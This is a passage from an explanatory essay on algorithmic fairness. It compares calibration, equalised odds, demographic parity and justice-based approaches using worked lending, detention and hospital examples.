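Under this rule, good borrowers in A lose 13 loans and those in B gain about one. The rule also more than doubles the number of loans in B that end in default. Philosophers have a related objection to equality, called the levelling-down objection, that a policy can achieve it by harming the better-off without helping anyone else. This rule helps B slightly, but much less than it harms A.

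Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, explain why this happens. Changing the cut-off, or randomising around it, can trade false positives for false negatives, but it cannot make the score more informative. The lender could instead level up by approving enough applicants in B that 80% of the group's good borrowers get loans. With the same scores, it would have to approve 48 of B's 80 low scorers at random, and about 38 of them would default.

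The objection is weaker if a flag means detention, because A then benefits. But wrongful detentions rise by more in B than they fall in A, so the total still goes up.

Weerts and colleagues also identify a possible exception when places are scarce, as with job interviews, because rejecting someone from an advantaged group can open a place for someone else. In the example, A loses about 16 places but only six or seven go to B, so the employer would have to fill the rest another way. The randomness is also open to objection, because the employer rejects about a third of A's high scorers by lottery and could not tell any of them why someone else with the same score got an interview.

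### Eight evaluations of adjusted cut-offs

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (September 2026) applied a standard tool to real data. The tool chooses separate cut-offs for each group after a model has been trained. The study ran eight evaluations on seven independent datasets, covering re-arrest, income, bar exam results (twice), consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare use and school grades. Each evaluation used two or three kinds of model, giving 21 combinations of evaluation and model. The study adjusted each model once for equalised odds and once for demographic parity.

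When set to equalised odds, the tool narrowed the gap in error rates in 15 of the 21 combinations and widened it in six. It worked best on large gaps. Of the 14 combinations that started with a gap of more than 20 percentage points, 12 improved, and in one of the bar exam models the gap fell from 53 points to less than one. But of the seven that started below 10 points, four got worse, including a farm-loan model whose gap grew from 7 points to 18. Adjusting for demographic parity produced a similar pattern, narrowing nine of 14 large gaps and widening three of the four that started below 5 points.

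There is reason for some caution about these counts. Five of the 12 large gaps that narrowed under equalised odds came from the same bar exam data. The study also compared the best- and worst-treated groups however small they were, and its COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without the smallest groups, one COMPAS model's initial gap was 30 points instead of 100. Three of the six failures involved random forests, which can fit their training data almost perfectly. The tool set its cut-offs using the same data, so those cut-offs may have worked poorly on new people.

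The consumer-loan results show why an adjustment should not be judged by the gap alone. One model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After adjustment, the rates were almost equal, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted. If a lender had refused everyone the model flagged, the adjustment would have made refusal rates nearly equal, but many more poor borrowers would have been turned away. The adjustment tool also used a different accuracy target from the original model, and the study did not measure how much of the increase in predicted defaults came from that change.

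### Better information about the worse-served group

The levelling-down objection applies to closing the gap in error rates by making predictions worse for the better-served group. A decision-maker can sometimes close the gap by gathering more information instead. Weerts and colleagues suggest improving the model's accuracy for the group it serves worst, where the data allow it.

Suppose the lender in the 200-person example finds new records that identify ten of B's low scorers as likely to repay, and eight of them do. The lender raises these ten scores to 0.8 and approves the loans. Good borrowers in B now get loans 75% of the time instead of 50%, compared with 80% in A. Mistakes in B fall from 20 to 14, and nobody in A loses a loan. The score is still calibrated within groups if the lender lowers the scores of the remaining 70 people in B to 0.11, since eight of those 70 repay. The false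 positive rates remain unequal, at 20% in A and 8.8% in B, but here the difference mostly reflects loans to people in A who default.

Hellman also sees improving accuracy as the most promising remedy, and points out that this may require using race in the algorithm. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of unstable housing, which might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones. A model given defendants' race could use housing only where it is informative. Many developers assume that US discrimination law forbids this, but Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than they think.

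Useful new data may not exist, though, and collecting them can be intrusive. If the score works badly for a group that the authorities already watch closely, its members may reasonably object to more data collection, even if it would lead to fewer mistakes.

### Keeping equalised odds and weakening calibration

Nielsen and Stewart instead assume that equalised odds is necessary for fairness and look for a part of calibration that is compatible with it. They use "equalised odds" to mean the comparison of average scores called balance in the 200-person example. Their proposal, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If 25% of a group reoffend, for instance, a score that puts every member's risk above 25% violates Spanning.

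Calibration within groups guarantees Spanning, but Spanning is much weaker. Still, like calibration within groups, Spanning could hold for every possible group only if the score were perfect. Some of those groups would contain just one person, whose base rate is either 0 or 1, and the score would have to match it. By contrast, a score could meet Chouldechova's weaker form of calibration for every possible group while giving 0 to everyone who reoffends and 1 to everyone who doesn't.

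Nielsen and Stewart use a six-person example to show that Spanning and equalised odds are compatible. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3, so anyone who noticed the pattern could predict perfectly. The 200-person example is a more realistic test. Under the equalised-odds rule, flagged people score 0.735 and the rest score 0.270. The base rates, 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B, both lie between those scores, so Spanning holds even though the rule makes about 54 mistakes. Giving everyone a score of 0.41 would also equalise the groups, but that score is uninformative and violates Spanning because neither base rate is 0.41.

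But it would also allow a lottery. If a court tossed a coin to give each person a score of 0.735 or 0.270, Spanning would hold, and in large groups people with the same outcome would have nearly the same average score. In response to worries about gaming, Nielsen and Stewart say that no general method can guarantee both conditions without knowing people's outcomes. This is true if the averages must be exactly equal, but a lottery could come close enough to satisfy most auditors. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that the two conditions are sufficient for fairness, so they could also require the score to be informative.

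The larger drawback is that the same score no longer means the same chance of the outcome in both groups. Under the equalised-odds rule, a person with a score of 0.735 has an 80% chance of the outcome in A and a 65% chance in B. Spanning allows this difference because it only compares each group's base rate with its range of scores. It is therefore an option for people who already consider equal error rates more important, but it gives defenders of calibration little reason to change their minds.

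## Testing the case for demographic parity

The standard objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. In the 200-person example, a lender that knew exactly who would repay would lend to 50 people in A and 32 in B. To lend to 41 people in each group, it would have to refuse nine people in A who would repay and lend to nine in B who would default.

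This objection assumes that the recorded difference in repayment is real and that the lender may fairly base decisions on it. The first assumption can be false because of how outcomes were recorded or who was included in the data. The second can be false if an injustice made repayment harder for people in B. These problems need different remedies, and demographic parity is only sometimes one of them.

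### Gaps that come from the records

Most measurements contain errors, but those errors do more damage when they are larger for one group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable workers and judges reliability by references. If past employers are quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who misses work equally often, a model trained on their references will learn the same bias.

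The same thing can happen with predictions of reoffending. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) considers two groups that reoffend equally often, although the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Suppose, for example, that groups A and B each contain 100 people. In each group, 40 of the 50 people with a riskier history reoffend, as do 10 of the other 50. The police record every offence in A but only 64% of those in B.

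| | People in each group | Reoffend, both groups | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier history | 50 | 80% | 80% | 51.2% |
| Other | 50 | 20% | 20% | 12.8% |
| All | 100 | 50% | 50% | 32% |

The recorded base rates are 50% and 32%, as in the original example, but here the whole gap comes from the police. A score calibrated to these records within each group gives people with riskier histories 0.8 in A and 0.512 in B. In both groups, 80% of people with such histories actually reoffend, so the score is badly miscalibrated for B. A court that detained everyone with a score above 0.6 would jail half of A and nobody in B, even though the groups behave identically.

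A model that didn't use group membership would avoid this disparity by giving everyone with a riskier history the same score, 0.656. But an auditor would see from the records that 80% of these people reoffended in group A and only 51% in group B, and would report the score as miscalibrated. Correcting the apparent miscalibration would bring the disparity back.

Demographic parity works well in this case. If the court flags the 50 riskiest people in each group, 80% of the flags are correct in both groups, and all the true error rates are 20%. But an auditor who calculated the false positive rates from the records would get 20% for A and 36% for B, and might conclude that the rule was unfair to B.

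The rule succeeds partly because the police miss the same share of offences among riskier and less risky people in B, so the score still ranks B's members correctly. If the police missed offences mainly in certain neighbourhoods, the ranking could be wrong, and flagging equal shares would not repair it. The rule also works only if missed offences explain the whole gap. A recorded rate of 32% could equally come from a true rate of 40% and police who record 80% of offences, and equal shares would then overcorrect. Where possible, it is therefore better to predict a less biased outcome, such as arrests for violent crime, which seem to depend less on policing than arrests in general.

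### People missing from the data

A base-rate gap can also arise because some people are missing from the data. The effect on the other measures depends on who is missing, as two changes to group B show:

| People from B in the data | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | High scorers with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32% | 5.9% | 50% | 80% |
| Half of those with the outcome missing | 19% | 5.9% | 50% | 67% |
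| Half of the low scorers missing | 40% | 11.1% | 33% | 80% |

When people are missing from the data because of their outcome, the error rates are still correct but the score looks miscalibrated. When they are missing because of their score, the calibration is still correct but the error rates are wrong. This fits a result by Anthis and Veitch that the blogger davidhoze reports in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*. Anthis and Veitch match equalised odds to data selected by outcome, calibration to data selected by the predictors, and demographic parity to measurement error.

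Sampling can also leave too few examples of a group for a model to learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that facial recognition worked worst for dark-skinned women, which they traced to training data with too few women and too few dark-skinned people. Even a representative sample may contain too few members of a small minority. The remedy is to collect more data, since imposing demographic parity would not make the software better at recognising faces.

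No parity measure would reveal that a bank had discouraged people from applying. If a random half of group B did not apply, the bank would still approve 20% of the applicants from B, and on average the calibration and error rates would also stay the same. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this point in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on machine learning.

### Two assumptions about the data

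*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement about fairness measures to unstated beliefs about the data. It distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on from the observed features that stand in for them. A college might care about grit, for example, but have only a survey that asks applicants how persistent they are.

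One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the observed features reflect people's real qualities closely enough to compare them correctly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in those qualities, so a large observed difference must come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues mention research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. A college that assumed equality would treat a gap between groups in those scores as a fault in the test.

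Demographic parity provably prevents discrimination if the groups are equal in their real qualities. Discrimination here means that the whole process, from real qualities to final decisions, distorts the distance between groups much more than the distances between people inside each group. If the groups are almost identical in their real qualities and parity makes their decisions almost identical too, the process cannot have changed the distance between them by much.

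The proof fails if the groups really differ. Suppose one group is somewhat better prepared and a biased test exaggerates its lead. Equal admission rates would remove the real difference along with the exaggeration, and the better-prepared group would be admitted less often than its qualifications warranted. A biased test therefore justifies parity only if the groups are equal in the qualities it was supposed to measure, which nobody can observe directly.

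Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the causes of the difference were outside the applicants' control. They treat the two readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same. But better measurements could refute the first reading, while they might not affect the second, because it is a moral claim.

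In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) uses these assumptions to reinterpret the contrast many researchers draw between group measures and individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Someone who trusts the observed features can use them to decide who is similar, or can choose a group measure such as calibration. But if they think a test is harder for one group, they have a reason to treat two people with different scores as similar.

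### Unjust differences

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) separate the two readings by adding an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. They call whatever makes groups with equal potential develop different abilities "life's bias". They borrow an example from Binns in which women have repaid loans less often than men. The cause may be measurement bias, if lenders let men pay late without recording it, or life's bias, if women are more often single parents and actually find repayment harder.

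Not all of life's bias is unjust. Some philosophers think parents do nothing wrong by reading to their children at bedtime, even if this habit is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in ability. If groups' outcomes differ only for reasons like this, no one has grounds to complain about the difference, and the objection to demographic parity stands. Others think any unchosen disadvantage is unjust if institutions could prevent it. The choice of measure can therefore depend on a theory of justice even when everyone agrees on the facts.

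Hertweck and colleagues reject, in both directions, the natural rule that parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has driven them apart. In their first counterexample, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so its babies are more often at risk of a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The treatment rates are unequal and the cause is unjust, yet nobody has a complaint about the test. Equalising the rates would leave a child with the disorder or give someone migraines without any benefit.

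The example works because an accurate prediction is best for everyone in it. That often isn't true elsewhere. For example, a defendant who would reoffend still wants to be released. The example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that a perfect predictor would be fair in court.

In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other mostly in the suburbs, because of mild and innocent preferences about neighbours. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so sending drones wherever they save the most lives might make city residents ten times as likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours more equal chances here, even though no injustice caused the difference, but that this should be balanced against the number of lives saved. They admit this case is less certain than the first.

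When the gap is real and unjust, a lender still has a reason not to rely on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hellman argues that people who deal with victims of injustice have a moral reason not to carry the injustice forward, though other reasons can outweigh this one. In the 200-person example, giving 35 loans to each group would mean lending to 15 randomly chosen low scorers in B. About 12 of them would default, and about 12 people in A who would have repaid would no longer get loans. If default ruins a borrower's credit, equal lending could add to the injustice it was meant to offset.

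### Changing the score or changing the conditions

Green calls a decision formally fair when the institution applies the same standard to everyone and considers only their characteristics at the time of the decision. A risk score that made no errors in any group would be formally fair, but a larger share of black defendants would still go to jail if discrimination had created conditions that made them more likely to reoffend. Judging substantive fairness means considering whether the decision reinforces a social hierarchy.

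Green proposes changing what happens before and after the decision, rather than adopting demographic parity. In college admissions, for example, a government could reduce the racial gap in school funding, so that racial disparities are smaller by the time students apply. It could also create more ways to live well without a degree, so that rejection does less harm. These changes would make the impossibility theorem matter less, though it would still be true.

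Others accept that the conditions are unjust but would correct them elsewhere and leave the score alone. Hedden, for example, proposes keeping a fair algorithm and compensating the people it burdens. Barocas and colleagues describe a broader approach, in which the government uses taxpayers' money to give people of equal ability and ambition the same prospects throughout their lives. On this view, it would be odd to make a bank pay for unequal schools just because their effects show up at the bank. An accurate score also lets people track the gap and see whether the repairs are working.

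But an applicant who needs a place this year gains little from better primary schools. Barocas and colleagues also describe a middle view, under which decision-makers should discount some differences caused by past injustice, especially in decisions that can change someone's life. A university might admit students from poor schools and pay for summer classes to help them catch up. Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that an institution may never recover such costs, and that a strict version of this view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it.

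The handbook chapter *Fairness* argues that fairness in the sense of calibration has no value without just background institutions, so other values of justice should take priority. This seems too strong. Unjust institutions are a reason to give calibration less weight, but a defendant living under them can still reasonably complain if a judge jails them on weaker evidence than it takes to jail someone of another race.

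The case for parity is stronger when the institution can help the people it selects succeed. A university can narrow the gap in preparation by teaching the students it admits, whereas a lender that only provides money may cause more defaults. Barocas and colleagues warn that equal decisions now don't always produce equality later, so an institution that adopts parity for this reason should track what happens to the people it selects.

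### Comparing matched people

Another approach is to compare only people who are alike apart from their group. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that applying equalised odds and predictive parity to matched people resolves the conflict between them. Suppose that in the 200-person example the score captures every relevant trait. Matching each of B's 20 high scorers with a high scorer in A, and each of A's 50 low scorers with a low scorer in B, leaves 70 people in each group with the same mix of scores. The base rates are therefore equal, and the flag has the same error rates and reliability in both groups.

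The comparison leaves out 30 high scorers in A. A court would detain these people, including six who would not have been re-arrested. Anyone who thinks A's higher scores result from injustice will object that matching has removed the people the complaint was about.

The same problem arises in a case from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes. Within departments, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better, but they applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. If we match applicants by department, the gap disappears. That clears the university only if department is a legitimate basis for comparison.

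Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the problem starts with treating sex and choice of department as separate traits. Causal models of discrimination usually assume that one factor can be changed while the rest stay the same, for example by changing the sex on an application but not the applicant's choice of department. But they think that many supposed effects of sex, including social expectations, are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a particular society. If being steered towards mathematics is part of being a man, an algorithm that rewards mathematics degrees is already using sex, even if nobody recorded the applicants' sex.

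The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a reply by Weinberger, who would study the signals of race or sex instead of the whole social category. For example, a researcher can change the name on a job application and nothing else. If the employer then decides differently, the researcher has found discrimination, regardless of which theory of sex or race is correct.

Weinberger's reply successfully defends this kind of test, but the test cannot show whether the employer should reward mathematics degrees at all. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that matching people on such a trait treats it as a legitimate difference between them. If we went further and concluded that statistics based on group labels give no information about fairness, we would also have to reject demographic parity, which needs the same labels, and it would be hard to show how many women a university had turned away.

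In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim make the choice of traits explicit by asking which causal routes from group to outcome a decision-maker may use, for reasons such as business necessity. The result is demographic parity if no route is acceptable, a form of predictive parity if every route is, and one of many positions in between if only some are. Their method doesn't decide which routes are acceptable, so it doesn't settle the dispute about mathematics degrees or income.

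### Telling the causes apart

A decision-maker usually cannot identify the cause of a gap from the data used to train the score. Each diagnosis needs other evidence:

| Suspected cause | Evidence for it | Sign that the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biased records | The gap narrows on a second measure of the outcome that different people recorded | The gap is just as large on the second measure |
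| People missing from the data | The gap narrows after adding a random sample of the people left out | Adding them changes little |
| Injustice that changed the outcome | The gap survives both checks, and there is evidence linking it to specific unequal treatment | The gap remains after the unequal treatment and its effects have ended |
| A difference that raises no complaint | The gap survives both checks, and there is a good argument for holding people to its cause | The gap closes when people get the same schooling, credit or other opportunities |

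The gap may have more than one cause, so a second measure that closes half of it is a reason to correct the records and keep investigating.

A wrong diagnosis can look right in the records. If the police record fewer offences in B every year, a score calibrated to their records will pass the calibration check every year. Adopting demographic parity doesn't reveal the mistake either. When unequal recording caused the whole gap, flagging 50 people in each group was the right policy, but 80% of those flagged in A and 51% in B had the outcome in the records. When the gap is real and the court flags 35 people in each group of the original example, the figures are 80% and 54%. These results are so similar that the court needs the second measure to know whether it has corrected a bias or created one.

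## Deriving the measure from what people are owed

A court that knows why its base rates differ still has to decide how to treat the people in front of it. The arguments so far began with a measure and looked for a reason to adopt it. Several philosophers and computer scientists instead start with a claim about what an institution owes people and derive the measure from it.

The decision-maker answers four questions in order:

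1. What does the decision do to each person's interests?
2. Which feature gives people an equal claim to the benefit, or to protection from the harm?
3. How should benefits be distributed among people with equal claims?
4. Which groups may complain if the distribution goes wrong?

These questions follow the four components in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022). To answer the first, the decision-maker puts a value on each combination of decision and outcome, such as a loan that the borrower repays or one that ends in default. A prediction that nobody acts on has no such values. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz accept this consequence in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, arguing that fairness concerns how decisions affect people's lives and that predictions alone have no effect on them.

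### Equal claims and equal prospects

The simplest answer to the third question is equality. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, turn it into a principle: people with equal claims should have the same expected benefit, whichever group they belong to. Write U for the benefit a person gets, J for whatever justifies giving some people more than others, and G for the group. Fair equality of chances then requires, for every value j,

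> E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

where E is the average. J could be need, effort, merit or something else, and a theory of justice has to supply it.

Under this principle, a procedure can be fair even when bad luck leads to unjust outcomes. If a court convicts some innocent people and acquits others, the outcome is unjust to those it convicts. But Loi and colleagues call the procedure unfair only if the mistakes fall more heavily on one socially salient group, meaning a group whose membership shapes how people deal with each other in many parts of life. Convicting more innocent people born on odd dates would not make the procedure unfair.

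The philosopher John Broome defends a stricter view, that individuals with equal claims should get equal chances. If a flag is the benefit and the outcome is the claim, the equalised-odds rule for the 200 people satisfies fair equality of chances but not Broome's view. It flags 54.1% of the people with the outcome in each group, but their individual chances differ. In A, 40 of them have a 68% chance of a flag and 10 have no chance. In B, 16 are certain to be flagged and 16 have an 8% chance.

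The familiar measures follow from different choices of U and J. Suppose the people flagged get a loan, which is the benefit, and people who repay have one claim while people who default have another. The average benefit among repayers is the share of them who get loans, so equality requires equal false negative rates. Among defaulters, it requires equal false positive rates, and the two requirements together are called equalised odds.

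If we swap the two variables, the outcome is the benefit and the decision determines people's claims. The average benefit among flagged people is then the share of them who have the outcome, so equality between groups requires predictive parity.

| People with equal claims | Benefit | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the same outcome | The decision | Equalised odds |
| Those who have the outcome (nobody else has a claim) | The decision | Equal opportunity |
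| Those who get the same decision | The outcome | Predictive parity, and the same test for unflagged people |
| Those with the same score | The outcome | Calibration, in Chouldechova's weaker form |
| Everyone | The decision | Demographic parity |

The last row, demographic parity, goes beyond the two measures Loi and colleagues derive. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) had already interpreted demographic parity as the assumption that everyone is equally deserving, and Baumann and colleagues include it as the case in which no feature distinguishes one person's claim from another's.

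Baumann and colleagues also prove when each match holds, and some matches need stronger assumptions than others. Among people with the same outcome, the average benefit depends only on what share of them get a flag. Equalised odds therefore follows as long as the flag's value is not zero and is the same in both groups. Demographic parity needs the stronger assumption that a flag is worth the same to people with the outcome and people without it. A lender who believes that everyone has an equal claim, but that a loan harms a borrower who defaults, should therefore not adopt demographic parity.

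### Cash for pupils and warnings for drivers

Loi and colleagues apply the principle to a city that gives cash to children at risk of leaving school early. They assume the money benefits every child equally and that only children who would otherwise leave have a claim to it. Under these assumptions, the benefit is the decision and the claim is the outcome, so the city should use equalised odds.

Loi and colleagues admit that the result has an odd side effect. If the 200 people were these children and the city used the equalised-odds rule, 35% of the children in A who got no cash would leave school, compared with 20% in B. A parent in A could fairly ask why the city stopped where it did. Loi and colleagues reply that violating either measure is counterintuitive in some way, so the best anyone can do is give a moral argument for accepting one of the two results.

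Their example for predictive parity is stranger. A company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those who seem unlikely to crash fatally. On the theory used here, drivers who race have a claim to survive only if the company recommended that they race. Survival is the benefit, so recommended drivers from every group should be equally likely to survive. Loi and colleagues concede that they chose this theory to make the example work. The theory ignores the pleasure of racing and every injury short of death. They suggest insurance as a more natural example, since customers who pay the same premium could reasonably expect the same average payout.

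In both cases, people can respond to the decision, the driver by heeding the warning and the customer by refusing the premium. But a defendant cannot decline a high-risk label, and it would be odd for the court's own label to determine what the court owes the defendant. Anyone who wants to derive predictive parity for detention this way needs a different reason for treating the label as a claim.

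The choice of groups can also be disputed. Suppose a teacher misjudges young students' papers more often, and one religious group happens to be younger. Beigang thinks this is unfair to the young but not to the religious group. Loi and colleagues think it is unfair to both if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society. Baumann and colleagues require group membership to have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome, so they might agree with Beigang if some third factor explained the link between age and religion.

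### Patterns other than equality

All the standard measures demand equality. Baumann and colleagues keep the other three components and let the pattern vary:

- **Maximin** picks the rule under which the worst-off group does as well as possible, and allows any inequality that results.
- **Priority for the worse off** adds up the groups' average benefits but multiplies the worst-off group's by a number k greater than 1. Maximin is the limit as k grows.
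- **Sufficiency** requires every group's average benefit to reach a threshold t, and ignores inequality above it.

Baumann and colleagues test the idea on a cancer drug, and their values can be applied to the 200-person example. Suppose the 200 people are patients and the outcome is tolerating the drug. Over the next year, a patient who gets the drug and tolerates it loses nothing, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, and a treated patient with side effects is free of cancer but loses 0.8. Every patient has an equal claim, both groups are entitled to complain, and the hospital has enough of the drug for everyone.

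A patient with a score of 0.8 loses 0.16 on average with the drug (0.2 × 0.8) and 0.40 without it. For a patient with a score of 0.2, the drug raises the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.64. The average losses per patient are:

| Who gets the drug | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score of 0.8 | 0.280 | 0.352 |
| 35 people in each group | 0.316 | 0.388 |
| The equalised-odds rule | 0.319 | 0.368 |
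| 20 high scorers in each group | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Nobody | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Under strict equality, the hospital would choose the fourth rule, because it has the smallest losses of any rule that makes the groups equal. The hospital would refuse the drug to 30 high scorers in A, and nobody in B would be better off. If the law also required the hospital to treat patients with the same score alike, it could equalise the losses only by treating nobody.

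Under maximin, the hospital goes back to the first rule. B is the worst-off group, and no rule can bring its loss below 0.352. The fourth rule does equally well for B, so maximin alone allows both, but a tie-break in favour of the other group selects the first. Priority for the worse off selects the first rule without a tie-break, whatever the value of k. The result under sufficiency depends on the threshold. If no group may lose more than 0.36, the first and fourth rules pass, but if the limit is 0.30, no rule does.

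Giving the drug to 35 people in each group satisfies demographic parity, but it makes both groups worse off by the same amount and leaves the gap between them at 0.072. Baumann and colleagues use their drug example to object that equal treatment rates can harm the minority they were meant to help.

The conflict between equality and maximin disappears if the drug is scarce. With only 40 doses, the hospital does best for the worst-off group by treating 20 high scorers in each group, which is also what equality requires. Maximin therefore differs most from equality when taking treatment away from one group would not help the other.

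### Pairing theories of justice with measures

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, starts further back, with whole theories of justice, and matches each to the measures it supports. The test case is an invented risk score for 600 white and 200 black prisoners:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 270 | 90 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 30 | 10 |
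| Low risk, reoffend | 20 | 50 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 280 | 50 |

On one approach, designers are responsible for what they intend, which is to classify people, so the groups are compared by how often their labels are right. The score looks fair if only the high-risk label is compared, because half of each group gets that label and it is right 90% of the time in both. Leben's version of this approach also covers the low-risk label, which is right for 93% of the white prisoners who get it but only 50% of the black prisoners who do, so the score is unfair on this approach too.

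A compensation approach counts the people the score makes worse off, who here are prisoners wrongly labelled high-risk (9.7% of white prisoners who do not reoffend and 16.7% of black ones). Leben objects that this approach would permit any disparity in mistakes that benefit prisoners, such as releasing people who go on to reoffend.

Libertarians think people are entitled to shares in proportion to what they contributed. To apply this view, Leben treats a group's base rate as its contribution, so a gap in error rates is unfair only if it exceeds the gap in base rates. The base rates are 48.3% and 70%, a gap of 21.7 points, while the false positive rates differ by only 7 points. But Leben's formula uses proportions, and as a ratio the gap in false positive rates is larger than the gap in base rates (1.72 against 1.45). It is also hard to see why reoffending more often should entitle a group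 to more mistakes. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, say it is unclear how to express a theory like Robert Nozick's as a fairness measure at all, since it judges holdings by how people acquired them.

Theories of desert compare people who have earned the same thing. If what they have earned is the outcome itself, the resulting measure is equal opportunity. The score fails this measure because it flags 93% of white reoffenders and 64% of black ones. Effort is hard to separate from luck, however, because people owe even their capacity for hard work partly to their parents and schools.

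Leben's utilitarian approach gives a sum to maximise rather than a parity measure. Leben invents values for the prisoners and the public that make detention worthwhile when the risk of reoffending exceeds one third. Leben then multiplies by 1.4 the stakes for black prisoners who would not reoffend, because needless detention adds to a history of deprivation. This raises the cut-off for black prisoners to 41%. Fairness enters the calculation only through this weight, which Leben takes from the ratio of the base rates without explaining why that ratio measures the harm.

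Another, more general objection to pairing principles with measures is that the two can conflict even when the principle is clear. Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to everyone and go to the best-qualified applicants. Equalised odds can violate this principle, although it seems to match it. If the 200 people are applying for jobs, the equalised-odds rule turns away about a third of A's high scorers because they are in A. Hiring everyone with a score of 0.8 satisfies the principle as far as the evidence allows, but violates equalised odds.

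A more demanding principle, substantive equality of opportunity, adds that everyone must have had a sufficient chance to become qualified. The metric closest to it is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Here too, a decision can satisfy either one and violate the other. An employer who needs Spanish speakers may favour applicants who grew up speaking the language at home, so some decisions would change with the applicant's ethnicity. These decisions would still satisfy the principle if every applicant could have learned Spanish at school. By contrast, a law school might select on a course that only one of two local colleges offered. If both colleges have the same racial mix, the rule can pass the counterfactual test, although half the applicants never had the chance to take the course.

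These cases show that Leben's pairings are defaults that fail in some circumstances. The objection applies less to fair equality of chances, because Loi and colleagues state the conditions under which each measure follows from the principle and claim only that the principle is necessary for fairness. An employer could satisfy the principle and still violate formal equality of opportunity.

### Where the disagreement goes

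The hospital example also shows how much of the dispute the method settles. With the pattern fixed at equality, B's 20 high scorers always get the drug, but the number treated in A depends on what gives patients a claim. If every patient has an equal claim, the hospital should treat 20 of the 50 high scorers in A. If only patients who would tolerate the drug have a claim, it should treat the same share of those patients in each group, and the least harmful way to do that is to treat about 31 high scorers in A. If patients with the same chance of tolerating the drug have equal claims, it should treat all 50, since high scorers in both groups then lose 0.16 on average and low scorers in both lose 0.40.

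So anyone who already prefers demographic parity, equal opportunity or calibration can find a claim that implies it. The method moves the disagreement to the second question without resolving it. This still helps, because people can argue for or against a claim in ways they can't argue about a false negative rate. A doctor can argue, for example, that nobody has a claim to a treatment that would harm them. People can also agree on a claim for different reasons, as a utilitarian and a believer in individual rights do when both want every patient to count equally.

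The danger is that a developer will choose the claim only after seeing which measure the system passes. Loi and colleagues defend their principle by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This method allows revision, and the hospital had a good reason to abandon strict equality when it led to treating nobody. But the hospital is revising its principle honestly only if it accepts the new one in other cases, including inconvenient ones.

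Other procedures have the same problem. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, examines a decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki that selects a measure from the user's answers to questions about policy and data. If a bank wants to help an underprivileged group get its proportional share of loans, the tree selects demographic parity. But Liu and colleagues found that this can leave the group worse off by giving its members more loans they can't afford. Different answers about the same bank lead to equal false positive rates. The tree selects a definite measure each time, but the user needs a view about what the bank owes its applicants to know which answers to give.

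Loi and Christen instead score each algorithm on six moral principles and weight the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman objects that nobody has explained how to set the scores or the weights, and that choosing between moral principles in the abstract may be harder than choosing between two errors in a particular case. Similarly, methods that calculate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness still require someone to pick one.

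Buijsman commits to one theory, that of John Rawls, who allowed social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged and preserve fair equality of opportunity. The developer identifies the most vulnerable group and focuses on the measure that affects it most. In the hospital, that measure is probably the false negative rate in B, because 16 patients in B miss a treatment they would have tolerated, while 4 suffer side effects. Yet equalising that rate would take the drug from about 19 high scorers in A and help nobody in B. Rawls's principle gives a reason not to equalise it, which the choice of measure alone does not provide. Weerts and colleagues similarly complain that the field's work on justifying measures has left developers with little guidance on which technique to use.

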